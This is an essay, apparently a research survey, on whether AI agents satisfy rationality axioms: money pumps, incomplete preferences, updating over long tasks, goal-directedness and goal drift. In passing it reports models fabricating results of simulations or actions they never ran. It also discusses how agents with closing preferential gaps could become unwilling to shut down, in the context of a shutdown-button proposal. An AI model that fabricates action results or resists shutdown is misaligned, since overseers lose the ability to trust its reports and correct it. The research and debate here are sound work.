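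Gustafsson recognises that his pump would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans, but he argues that rationality does not require this. He rejects resolute choice, which is following a plan even when one would not choose the same way without it. He examines six versions. For example, an agent might follow its plan against its current preferences, which he considers irrational. It might change its preferences to match the plan, but then the original preferences still look faulty. Or it might bind itself to the plan, but the original problem did not include that option.

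The policy most resembles a milder version, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson objects to this version because B is no longer available by the time of the last offer. Having passed up B is a sunk cost, so it gives the agent no reason to favour A over B−.

That may be right, but it shows only that taking B− would not be irrational. Keeping A would not be irrational either, and an agent that reliably keeps A will never lose its dollar. For the pump to work, Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that an agent must take precautions against a choice even when it is certain that it won't make it. He accepts this and admits that it may seem puzzling. In their later paper, Francis and Gustafsson also acknowledge that pumps for incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps for cyclic preferences.

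The reply gives even less support to the prediction about capable agents. A developer who wants an agent with gaps in its preferences does not have to show that rationality requires the policy, only get the agent to follow it. To follow it, the agent needs to remember the options it has refused and have some ability to plan.

### Missed gains and flipped coins

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also lose out by being too cautious. John Wentworth once described an agent that would trade neither anchovy pizza for mushroom nor mushroom for anchovy, and he thought this need not be a flaw. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he changed his mind and wrote that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves the agent worse off than another it could have followed.

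An agent that refuses every trade can miss out on money. Suppose an agent has anchovy, and a trader offers to swap it for mushroom and then to swap the mushroom for anchovy plus $1. If the agent has a preferential gap between anchovy and mushroom and accepts only swaps it strictly prefers, it will refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. This happens because it judges each swap separately. An agent with the same gap that looks ahead will make both swaps, because it prefers anchovy plus $1 to anchovy alone.

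*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a 2023 post that replies to Wentworth and David Lorell, proves that an agent can avoid ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain without having complete or even fully transitive preferences. The agent sets aside any plan that is strictly worse than another plan it has or had, and picks freely among the rest. The result holds even when chance affects the outcomes, as long as the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

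Gaps still cause trouble when an agent has to compare gambles. Suppose a coin flip will decide the career of the person torn between law and poetry. With the plain gamble, heads makes her a lawyer and tails a poet. The sweetened gamble swaps the careers and adds a dollar either way. Her chance of each career is the same, so the sweetened gamble seems clearly better. Yet however the coin lands, she will have no preference between the result she gets and the one the other gamble would have given her.

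Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should take the sweetened gamble, because the two gambles are equally fulfilling overall and the sweetened one pays more. Someone who looked only at each result separately could choose the plain gamble and give up the dollar. That looks wasteful, but it isn't a money pump, since she will not end up with something she prefers less than what she turned down. Merely refusing to take anything worse than an earlier option would therefore not prevent this choice.

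### Whether the policy completes the agent's preferences

Defenders of the original argument reply that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction completes a cycle. That is true of an agent that forgets what it has turned down, but not of one that follows the policy.

They also ask for an example of a powerful agent that doesn't maximise expected utility and doesn't throw things away. The job-swapping agent is a small example, and nothing in the reasoning limits how capable it is or how many gaps it has in its preferences. A rock also throws nothing away, but only because it wants nothing. It is a bad comparison because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which satisfies completeness.

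A better objection is that the policy gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent swaps A for B and then declines to swap B for A plus $1. From then on it will refuse both A and A plus 50 cents, because they are worse than the A plus $1 it turned down. It now behaves as though it preferred B to either of them. After enough choices, it might behave as though it had a complete ranking.

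The answer matters for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. If experience closed the gaps, the agents could also become unwilling to shut down.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up but can't conclude that it preferred the hay, because it chose arbitrarily between two acceptable plans and is now carrying one out. The post argues that the same is true of an agent that knows what choices it may face.

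An agent can't plan for options it has never considered. For a class of cases where an agent meets such options and there are no chance events, the post proves that some sets of options always remain unranked, however many choices the agent makes. The number of mutually incomparable options also permanently limits how much of the ranking the agent can fill in.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this solution only moves the problem to the start, because the agent completes its preferences when it picks a plan. The objection has some merit, since someone watching a single run can probably find a utility function that fits everything the agent does.

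A utility function would be harder to fit to several runs from the same starting point. Suppose the agent sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, and its choices between A plus $1 and B vary in the same way, but it always picks A plus $1 over A. On the usual reading, the agent is indifferent in the first two cases, so A and A plus $1 have the same utility, which conflicts with the third. No single utility function allows all three patterns, unless one adds random errors that happen to appear only when B is involved.

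An agent with a complete ranking would arguably be simpler, because it would not have to remember what it had refused. That might be a reason to expect training to produce complete preferences, but it does not show that an agent needs them to avoid exploitation.

### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Proponents sometimes support the first premise with Dutch books, which do involve sure losses. But a Dutch book exposes a conflict among an agent's credences, not among its preferences. An invoice agent with coherent credences could still have cyclic preferences among paying, querying and rejecting, and no set of bets at its stated odds would reveal the cycle. It could also have a gap in its preferences, with no ranking between paying an honest supplier late and asking a busy manager for help. De Finetti's theorem does not provide the utilities the agent would need to maximise expected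 utility.

Proponents also cite the complete class theorem, which is closer to what they need. It states, roughly, that a policy for responding to observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so proponents can't use it to show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

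The representation theorems connect the axioms to expected utility, but they don't involve losses. An argument that avoiding losses requires expected utility therefore also needs the money pumps and the disputed principles they rely on.

### Whether capable agents avoid every exploit

Even if every violation of the axioms were exploitable, capable agents might not satisfy them. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the cyclic preferences Condorcet described, and they continue to do so under strong competitive pressure. Presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

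An exploitable preference does no harm until somebody exploits it. To do that, a trader would have to know about the cycle, want to profit from it, and have the right goods to offer. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect against most of the ways people take advantage of one another. A fraudster can fool the invoice agent with a convincing forgery even if its preferences aren't cyclic, and an investor with better information or a government with an army can likewise exploit those whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

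Making an agent coherent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it to spot forgeries. Following expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, and behaving as if it followed expected utility requires solving the same problem by other means. An agent that uses approximations will only approximately satisfy the axioms.

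An agent that designs its own successor might not want to remove a cycle in its preferences either. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original agent prefers C to A.

The argument still supports a much weaker prediction, that training that rewards competence should push agents towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often and where people are likely to exploit them. If an agent buys supplies every day and its cyclic preferences among suppliers cost it money, training will probably remove them, but it would have little effect on the agent's preferences about asteroid impacts.

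Training can also affect completeness for reasons unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose between two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. The paper treats this as a flaw, since a perfectly rational person who must choose between incomparable answers can look irrational. Such data may teach a model to give a definite answer every time, but a model that does so can still lack a complete ranking, because its choices may not respond to a small improvement in one option.

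The ladders that Ajayi and colleagues used could help to settle this, because each step improves an outcome slightly. If a model picked a comparison statement about half the time at every step, that would suggest a gap in its preferences, whereas picking it every time would just show a strong preference.

Finally, the conclusion would predict little even if it were true, since any behaviour fits some utility function. It becomes informative only with further assumptions about what the agent wants.

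## Consistency of beliefs and goals across many steps

Money-pump arguments involve several trades and assume that the agent's beliefs and preferences stay the same throughout. A language agent's beliefs and goals may change during a long task as it reads new documents, rereads its own output or receives corrections. A rational agent should make some of these changes, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify which ones, because they concern an agent's preferences at a single time.

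### Conditionalisation and tomorrow's credence

Under conditionalisation, an agent that learns something adopts its earlier credences conditional on what it learned. Suppose the invoice agent has a credence of 0.9 that an invoice is genuine before it looks for a matching purchase order. It believes that 90% of genuine invoices and 10% of forged ones have a matching order. Of 1,000 such invoices, 900 would be genuine, and 810 of those would have a matching order. The other 100 would be forged, and 10 of those would have one. If the agent finds an order, its credence should rise to 810/820, or about 0.988. If it finds none, its credence should fall to 90/180, or 0.5. With the utilities from the earlier example, it should pay in the first case and query in the second.

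The agent can't tell in advance which way its credence will go, but it can work out the average. It has an 82% chance of finding an order and an 18% chance of finding none, and 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is its credence today. The same holds for any agent that expects to conditionalise:

P(A) = Σₑ P(e)·Pₑ(A)

An agent's current credence in A should equal the expected value of Pₑ(A), the credence it will have after seeing evidence e. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It implies that an agent that expects to be more confident in A tomorrow, whatever evidence it finds, should already be more confident today.

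### A Dutch book over two days

An agent that breaks this rule can lose money even if its probabilities are coherent on each day. Let D be the largest gap, for any event, between the agent's current probability and the average of its later ones. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that a trader who knows how the agent updates can take up to D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, whatever happens.

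Take an agent with $100 and a credence of 0.75 that an invoice is genuine. It thinks that tomorrow's check is equally likely to pass or fail, and it will move to 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a fail. The average is 0.5, so D is 0.25. The trader makes three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair:

- Today, the trader sells the agent a ticket that pays $80 if the invoice is genuine. The price is 0.75 × $80, or $60.
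- Also today, the trader pays the agent $40 for a promise to hand over $80 times its new credence tomorrow. That will be $64 or $16, which averages $40.
- Tomorrow, the trader buys an identical $80 ticket from the agent at the new price, $64 or $16.

The third trade brings in exactly what the agent owes on its promise, and the two tickets cancel. The agent has $80 left, a loss of 20% (0.25/1.25). The trader can't use a larger stake because Reason and colleagues require the agent to be able to cover the largest payment it might owe. Since D is never more than 1, the agent can lose at most half its wealth in one update.

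The rule applies only to changes in belief that come from learning. Long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary to save space. An agent that has just read a supplier's signed confirmation can be sure that an invoice is genuine, yet expect to be less sure tomorrow, once the confirmation has dropped out of its context. Lowering its credence today for that reason would be unreasonable. A trader could exploit the agent, but this would be due to a flaw in its memory.

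Incoherence over time can also matter outside betting. An agent deciding what information to get next has to predict how that information will change its own predictions. Reason and colleagues tested this on statistical models, none of them language models, that had to choose which data to acquire. Two standard formulas for the value of new data always agree if the model is coherent. On a set of artificial problems, the two formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models was used. How much harm a disagreement did depended mainly on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its measured incoherence.

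### Updating on evidence in a prompt

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether language models follow conditionalisation when evidence arrives in their context. In one task, set in an invented laboratory called ProteinWorld, models had to work out which of eight made-up classes a protein belonged to. Each model received starting probabilities, the formulas linking each class to experimental results, and the results of up to six experiments, so the researchers could compare its probabilities with the correct ones. The other task was Twenty Questions with animals. It has no external answer, so the researchers compared a model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each reply.

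Without thinking mode, all five models were far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. Their average probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal agent that chose its own experiments. Three of the models had a thinking mode, which brought those three close to the correct probabilities in ProteinWorld, where most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, did as well as the ideal agent and was mostly consistent over the first ten questions of Twenty Questions.

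A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then reported results from a simulation it had never run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These results are encouraging for agents with tools, but ProteinWorld is a lenient test of consistency over time. The model saw the starting probabilities and every earlier result again at each step, so it could calculate its answer from scratch and never had to carry a belief forward. In theory this makes no difference, because conditionalising on six results at once gives the same answer as taking them one by one, but in practice an agent may no longer have access to the first three. The paper also found that models' forecasts were far less coherent across separate chats than within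 one, and it recommends that agents keep an explicit record of their probabilities.

### Drift without new evidence

A model learns nothing about the world by rereading its own answers, so if it answers the same question several times in a row, its probabilities should stay the same on average. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Drift to Coherence* with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They prompted each model to write a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers in view. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

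Collecting a few answers from the model separately and including them in the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Combining the two methods worked best.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which it can't access at the start. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Llama answered 78% of the commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers took its answer from a long list. With five separately collected answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%. So the probabilities a model settles on can be worse than the ones it started with, and pulling the early ones towards the later ones helps only if the later ones are good.

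Less drift did not always mean better calibration either. On the same questions, the typical gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 0.107 when asked directly and 0.067 after fine-tuning with five answers in the prompt. But without fine-tuning, adding the five answers increased the gap from 0.127 to 0.197. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no drift, and Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

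### Training on an ideal agent's guesses

An agent can also fail to change its mind when it should. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as flight-booking assistants for 624 simulated users with different tastes. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

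The Bayesian Assistant, an ideal program, began by giving all 624 possibilities equal probability and updated by Bayes' rule after each round. Its accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

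The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models. One version was trained on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other was trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
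|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training a model on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses works better than training it on the right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. In the first round nobody can know what the user wants, so a model trained on the right answer learns to produce something its evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian Assistant's guess is always the best one available given the evidence so far. The models had no training on hotels or shopping, so they seem to have learned something more general than which flights people like.

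With human users, the untrained models did well from the start but did not improve. Many people want cheap flights, so a model that always assumes this can do well except with users who have unusual preferences. The Bayesian-trained models kept improving and even outperformed the Bayesian Assistant, which does poorly when people's choices don't always match their stated preferences.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed inside these models. Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with the ideal choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers could read estimates of the user's tastes from the internal activity of both models. They then overwrote part of that activity with the pattern for a user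 with a particular taste. The Bayesian-trained model correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, giving equal weight to cases where the new belief required a change and cases where it didn't. The other model did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

Next, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the estimates they had read from each model and used the expected-utility formula to calculate the best recommendation. This raised agreement with the ideal choice by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model but by 9 for the model trained on correct answers. The model trained on correct answers therefore held some information that it did not use. The Bayesian-trained model had better beliefs and used nearly all of them, so its remaining errors came mostly from those beliefs. The researchers do not call it a genuine Bayesian decision maker, partly because they had to overwrite activity across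 many layers and words to get any effect.

Conditionalisation also gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. Language models generally break this rule, since the order of examples in a prompt affects their predictions, as *Everything Is Prediction* points out. For both trained versions of Gemma, however, shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change how often they agreed with the ideal choice.

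### Why any behaviour serves some goal

An agent can update its credences perfectly and still pursue nothing in particular. Even an agent that seems unable to stick to a goal, such as an invoice agent that repeatedly approves and cancels the same payment all day, can maximize expected utility. This is because expected utility theory allows utilities to depend on a whole history, meaning everything that happens and everything the agent does, rather than only on how things end up. If every history in which the agent acts exactly as this one does has a utility of 1, and all others have a utility of 0, then approving and cancelling all day gives the agent an expected utility of 1, the highest possible.

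Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018 to the idea that coherent agents must be goal-directed. The construction works for any fixed rule of behaviour, and even an agent that acts at random fits a utility function that values all histories equally. It also undermines the money-pump argument, because someone who pays $60 to end up with the contract she started with is maximising utility if that sequence of trades is what she values. Calling her irrational requires the assumption that she cares about the contract and the money and not about the trading, which is reasonable but isn't part of the axioms.

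The objection shows that a utility function is easy to fit to behaviour afterwards, but predicting behaviour with one is much harder. The function for the approving and cancelling agent just lists what the agent will do, so nobody could write it down without already knowing the behaviour. The goal "it wants the bills paid on time" is short and predicts what the agent will do with an invoice it has never seen.

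MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their definition of goal-directedness on this kind of prediction. A tester picks a utility function and imagines agents that pursue it at every level of competence, from random choice to perfect play. The real agent's score is how well the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts its actions. An agent that handles invoices correctly 80% of the time can therefore be goal-directed. However, the tester must start with a sensible utility function, because if any function over whole histories is allowed, the approving and cancelling agent gets a perfect score.

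*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely the agent's behaviour is under two ways of generating behaviour at random, one more goal-directed than the other, without starting from one chosen goal. For example, one could draw a goal at random and take the best way to achieve it, or draw the actions at random. Drawing goals at random would rarely produce behaviour that serves only a few contrived goals, so such behaviour would score low. The result depends on how one draws the goals, which is another assumption that the axioms do not specify.

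### Trying as hard as one can

Both definitions ask whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour. A user is more likely to want to know whether the agent is really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose team included Shah, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its abilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

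R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of random actions, and R* is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Even a weak agent scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully, and an agent that does no better than chance scores 0.

R* is difficult to determine, so the researchers estimated it from smaller tasks. In their simplest test, a model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% each time. In a separate task, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate which blocks it would pick if it measured just as carefully while building. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, the model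 scores 0.75.

Most of the eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when its only task was to measure the blocks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued to measure each one only once.

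Other tasks showed that the score differs from ability. In one, the model had to plan and build two towers of similar height, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and snippets of Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built as well as they had in the smaller tasks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model.

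A low score does not prove irrationality, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and an agent that cares about brevity as well as tower height may be right to stop measuring. The figures are also a poor guide to current agents, because the study left out thinking models, which often made up the results of their own actions, and the eight models it tested date from before mid-2025.

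*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that ability is also hard to separate from effort in general, since an agent that keeps failing may simply be unable to do the task. The agent in that study behaved much the same when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal did affect it, which violates Jiang and colleagues' third axiom and is one way an agent can drift from its task.

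### Systematic and random error on long tasks

Goal drift is a gradual shift, over a long run, from the assigned goal to another. Everitt and colleagues' score can't identify it, because an agent that made a partial effort throughout could get the same score as one that tried hard at first and then stopped trying. But they also tested persistence by knocking down a tower partway through and checking whether the model rebuilt it. Outside the Gemini family, models with higher scores were more likely to rebuild.

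Even a run that ends in the wrong place may be the result of a slip. To find out, a tester can repeat the task. An agent that has taken up a different goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, while slips should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics to separate the two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the agent's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

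For a forged invoice, the correct output is 1 for "query" and 0 for "pay". An agent that always pays has a squared error of 2, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that queries in eight runs out of ten and pays in the other two has an average output of 0.8 for "query" and 0.2 for "pay". Its squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and its variance is 0.32, so its total error is 0.4 and its incoherence is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The second agent is much better despite its higher incoherence, so a high incoherence score does not mean that an agent is bad.

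Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions, wherever the researchers could measure this. Those questions also tended to be harder, but the pattern remained when they split the answers to each science question, or the attempts at each programming task, into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent but about as accurate.

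As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which may mean that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

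They conclude that when advanced AI fails on hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though there are several reasons for caution.

The tasks used by Hägele and colleagues had known right answers, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably lacks knowledge rather than having a different goal. Conversely, an agent that steals from its employer by a new method each time has a steady goal but varied actions, and it would look incoherent to anyone who scored its actions instead of their outcome. Hägele and colleagues also report little sign of badly chosen training objectives in their tasks. They worry that systematic error would dominate where developers do reward the wrong thing.

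The measure can mislead when accuracy changes. On a two-option question scored by squared error, incoherence always equals the share of runs that are right. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" on a question by getting it right more often, which may explain some of the rise in incoherence with model size on hard questions. It doesn't readily explain the rise with longer reasoning, because accuracy was no higher there. But longer reasoning may not cause the inconsistency, since a model may write more because it is already unsure.

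Random error is easier to reduce than bias if the agent can try more than once. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. An agent can combine several answers in this way before it pays an invoice, but it can't average payments it has already made. On a long task, one early mistake can also affect everything that follows. An agent with an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

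### When to change course

An agent can change its mind about an action and still be consistent over time, by keeping to a policy it could have stated beforehand. Before looking for the purchase order, the invoice agent should be inclined to query the invoice, since 0.9 is below its threshold. If it then finds the order, it should pay. Its policy throughout is to pay if there is an order and query if there isn't. A tester can check for this consistency by asking the agent what it would do after each result, then giving it one of the results in a separate run, so that it can't simply repeat what it wrote.

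A tester can look for goal drift by presenting the same decision early and late in a long task, with the same relevant evidence. If the choices differ more between those two points than between repeated runs at one point, neither new evidence nor random error explains the change. The one remaining explanation that doesn't involve goal drift is that an agent with incomplete preferences may refuse an option late in the task because it turned down a better one earlier.

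Corrections from users are more difficult, because a correction can carry information, a new instruction or both. A user who says "that supplier changed banks in May" is providing evidence, and one who only asks "are you sure?" is providing weaker evidence. If users question 20% of an agent's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a question should lower the agent's credence in an answer from 0.9 to 0.75 (from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1). The agent should therefore neither drop its answer at once nor ignore the question. If the same user asks again without giving a reason, the second question adds very little evidence, because it probably comes from the same doubt. An agent whose confidence keeps falling with each repetition is counting one piece of evidence several times.

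New instructions are harder to account for because expected utility theory takes the agent's goals as given. Within the theory, an agent whose only goal is to pay this week's invoices has no reason to obey an order to stop. One solution is to make the agent's goal "do what the user wants" and treat instructions as evidence of what that is. An order to stop then changes the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and conditionalisation covers that change. The Bayesian Assistant updates its beliefs in this way when it learns a user's tastes from the flights they choose.

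But the Bayesian Assistant also assumes that a user's tastes never change. If a customer who has always taken the cheapest flight now says that comfort matters more, an agent that treated this statement as one more data point would keep booking cheap flights for some time, because most of its evidence supports the old preference. This would be consistent with its assumptions but wouldn't help the customer. To avoid this, the agent has to allow for people changing their minds, and give a clear statement of what someone wants now more weight than their past choices.

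Tests of goal-directedness should make the same allowance. An agent that rebuilds a tower after it falls by accident shows persistence, but if the user knocked the tower down and asked for a bridge, the agent should build the bridge instead.

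## The value and cost of reasoning before acting

In an experiment by Everitt and colleagues, models building towers measured the blocks less carefully than they could have, which made the towers somewhat shorter but saved effort. Judging whether they stopped measuring too soon would require knowing the value of another measurement and the effort it would take. Judging whether an agent stopped reasoning too soon requires the same information about further reasoning.

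### Good reasoning and good choices

One can judge a decision by the reasoning that led to it, or by the expected utility of the chosen action given all the evidence the agent had. The economist Herbert Simon called the first standard procedural rationality and the second substantive rationality.

Suppose the invoice agent checks the amount, the letterhead and the purchase order, combines them correctly and reaches a credence of 0.98. Paying then has an expected utility of 8.8, against 8 for querying, so it pays. Each step follows from the one before, but the agent never compared the bank account with the one on file. The account is new, and given that fact the credence should be 0.9, which lowers the expected utility of paying to 4. A second agent that calculates nothing and follows the rule "query any invoice with a new account number" picks the better action. Every agent with limited time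 leaves out some evidence, so a standard that calls reasoning unsound whenever it omits evidence would count all such agents' reasoning as unsound.

Real models can also reason poorly and still choose correctly. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, it wavered over whether a language model can prefer anything, concluded that it should answer "indifferent", and then chose the $30.

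Reasoning before acting can also make an agent perform worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where this happened to a model in charge of search and coding tools. Sometimes the model did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, when without reasoning it would have run code and got it right. In another case, it reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up before searching.

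A single good choice may be luck, and a written chain of reasoning may not have produced the choice it accompanies. It is therefore more useful to judge how well an agent's way of deciding works over many cases.

### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Simon argued in the 1950s that people can't compare every option and so look for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A purchasing agent that satisfices might buy the first suitable toner under $30 instead of checking every supplier. Satisficing realistically describes how limited agents decide, but it doesn't specify how good an option must be, so an agent that accepts any toner under $300 is also satisficing.

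Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a stricter standard in 1995, called bounded optimality. It applies expected utility to the agent's whole program instead of to each action:

best program = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in environment E. V already accounts for thinking time, because a slow program acts later.

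In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 invoices with new account numbers, 900 are genuine. A program that queries every invoice earns 8 per invoice, or 8,000 in total. A careful program that identifies every forgery earns an average of 9.8 per invoice, but if it has time for only 700 and the rest earn nothing, its total is 6,860, which is worse than querying them all. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program would finish and earn 9,800. If querying takes almost no time, a third program could earn 9,260 on the slower machine by checking 700 invoices carefully and querying the other 300.

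Bounded optimality also avoids a regress. An agent that decides how long to think must also decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. A bounded-optimal program only has to be the best one available, without having to prove it. However, nobody can search every program a machine could run or list every situation an agent will meet. In practice, one can show that an agent falls short by finding a better program for the same machine, but can rarely show that no better program exists.

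A more modest definition describes only an agent's limits. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), calls a language agent (k\*, ε)-rational if it correctly evaluates everything that could happen within k\* steps and has at most an ε probability of failing to choose the best strategy it can see at that depth. The definition requires nothing of the agent beyond k\* steps. With k\* set to 2, ε on 500 instances of strategic games was measured for four models that are now old, and was 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.157 for GPT-4, 0.207 for Llama 3 70B and 0.220 for Mixtral 8x22B.

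The definition is useful for someone designing an auction for such agents, who needs to know how far ahead they can plan. It is less useful as a standard of rationality, because it doesn't cover whether an agent should have planned further ahead. An agent that could easily plan ten steps ahead but stops at two can still qualify as rational up to two steps.

### The value of a computation

Russell and Eric Wefald had suggested in 1991 that an agent should treat each piece of thinking as an action with a value of its own. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, use their formula. In words, it is

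value of a computation = expected utility of the best action after it − expected utility of the best action now − cost

The first term is an average over the possible results of the computation. If no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

In the original invoice example, an agent with a credence of 0.95 expects 7 from paying and 8 from querying. Suppose it can first run a check that settles whether the invoice is genuine. There is a 95% chance that the invoice is genuine and the agent pays it, for 10, and a 5% chance that it is forged and the agent queries it, for 8. The expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. This is 1.9 more than the agent expects from querying without the check, so it should run the check only if it costs less than 1.9.

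The check is worth most, about 1.93, at the credence where paying and querying are equally good, so an agent shouldn't necessarily think hardest when it is most uncertain. At a credence of 0.5, the check is worth only 1, because the agent would otherwise query, and the check has an even chance of letting it gain 2 by paying instead. At 0.99, the check is worth 0.58, because it would rarely find an error.

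Most checks are inconclusive and usually worth less than a conclusive one. At a credence of 0.9, the search for a purchase order in the previous section is worth 1.04, while a conclusive check would be worth 1.8. A second look at a scan is worth nothing if it could only move the agent's credence from 0.95 to 0.94 or 0.96, because the agent would query either way.

Valuing one step at a time can mislead, though. If one more look could raise the credence to 0.96 at most, but two could raise it to 0.98, the first look seems pointless by itself, but the two together may be worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines a computation's value on the assumption that the agent continues optimally, and subtracts the cost of the whole sequence. Cognitive scientists have modelled human planning the same way, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains.

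Assigning a value to computation is in tension with coherence. Adding up the lines on an invoice brings no new evidence, so a logically omniscient agent would gain nothing from it. The formula for the value of a computation can therefore come from expected utility theory, but the assumption of logical omniscience must be dropped.

### What thinking mode changes

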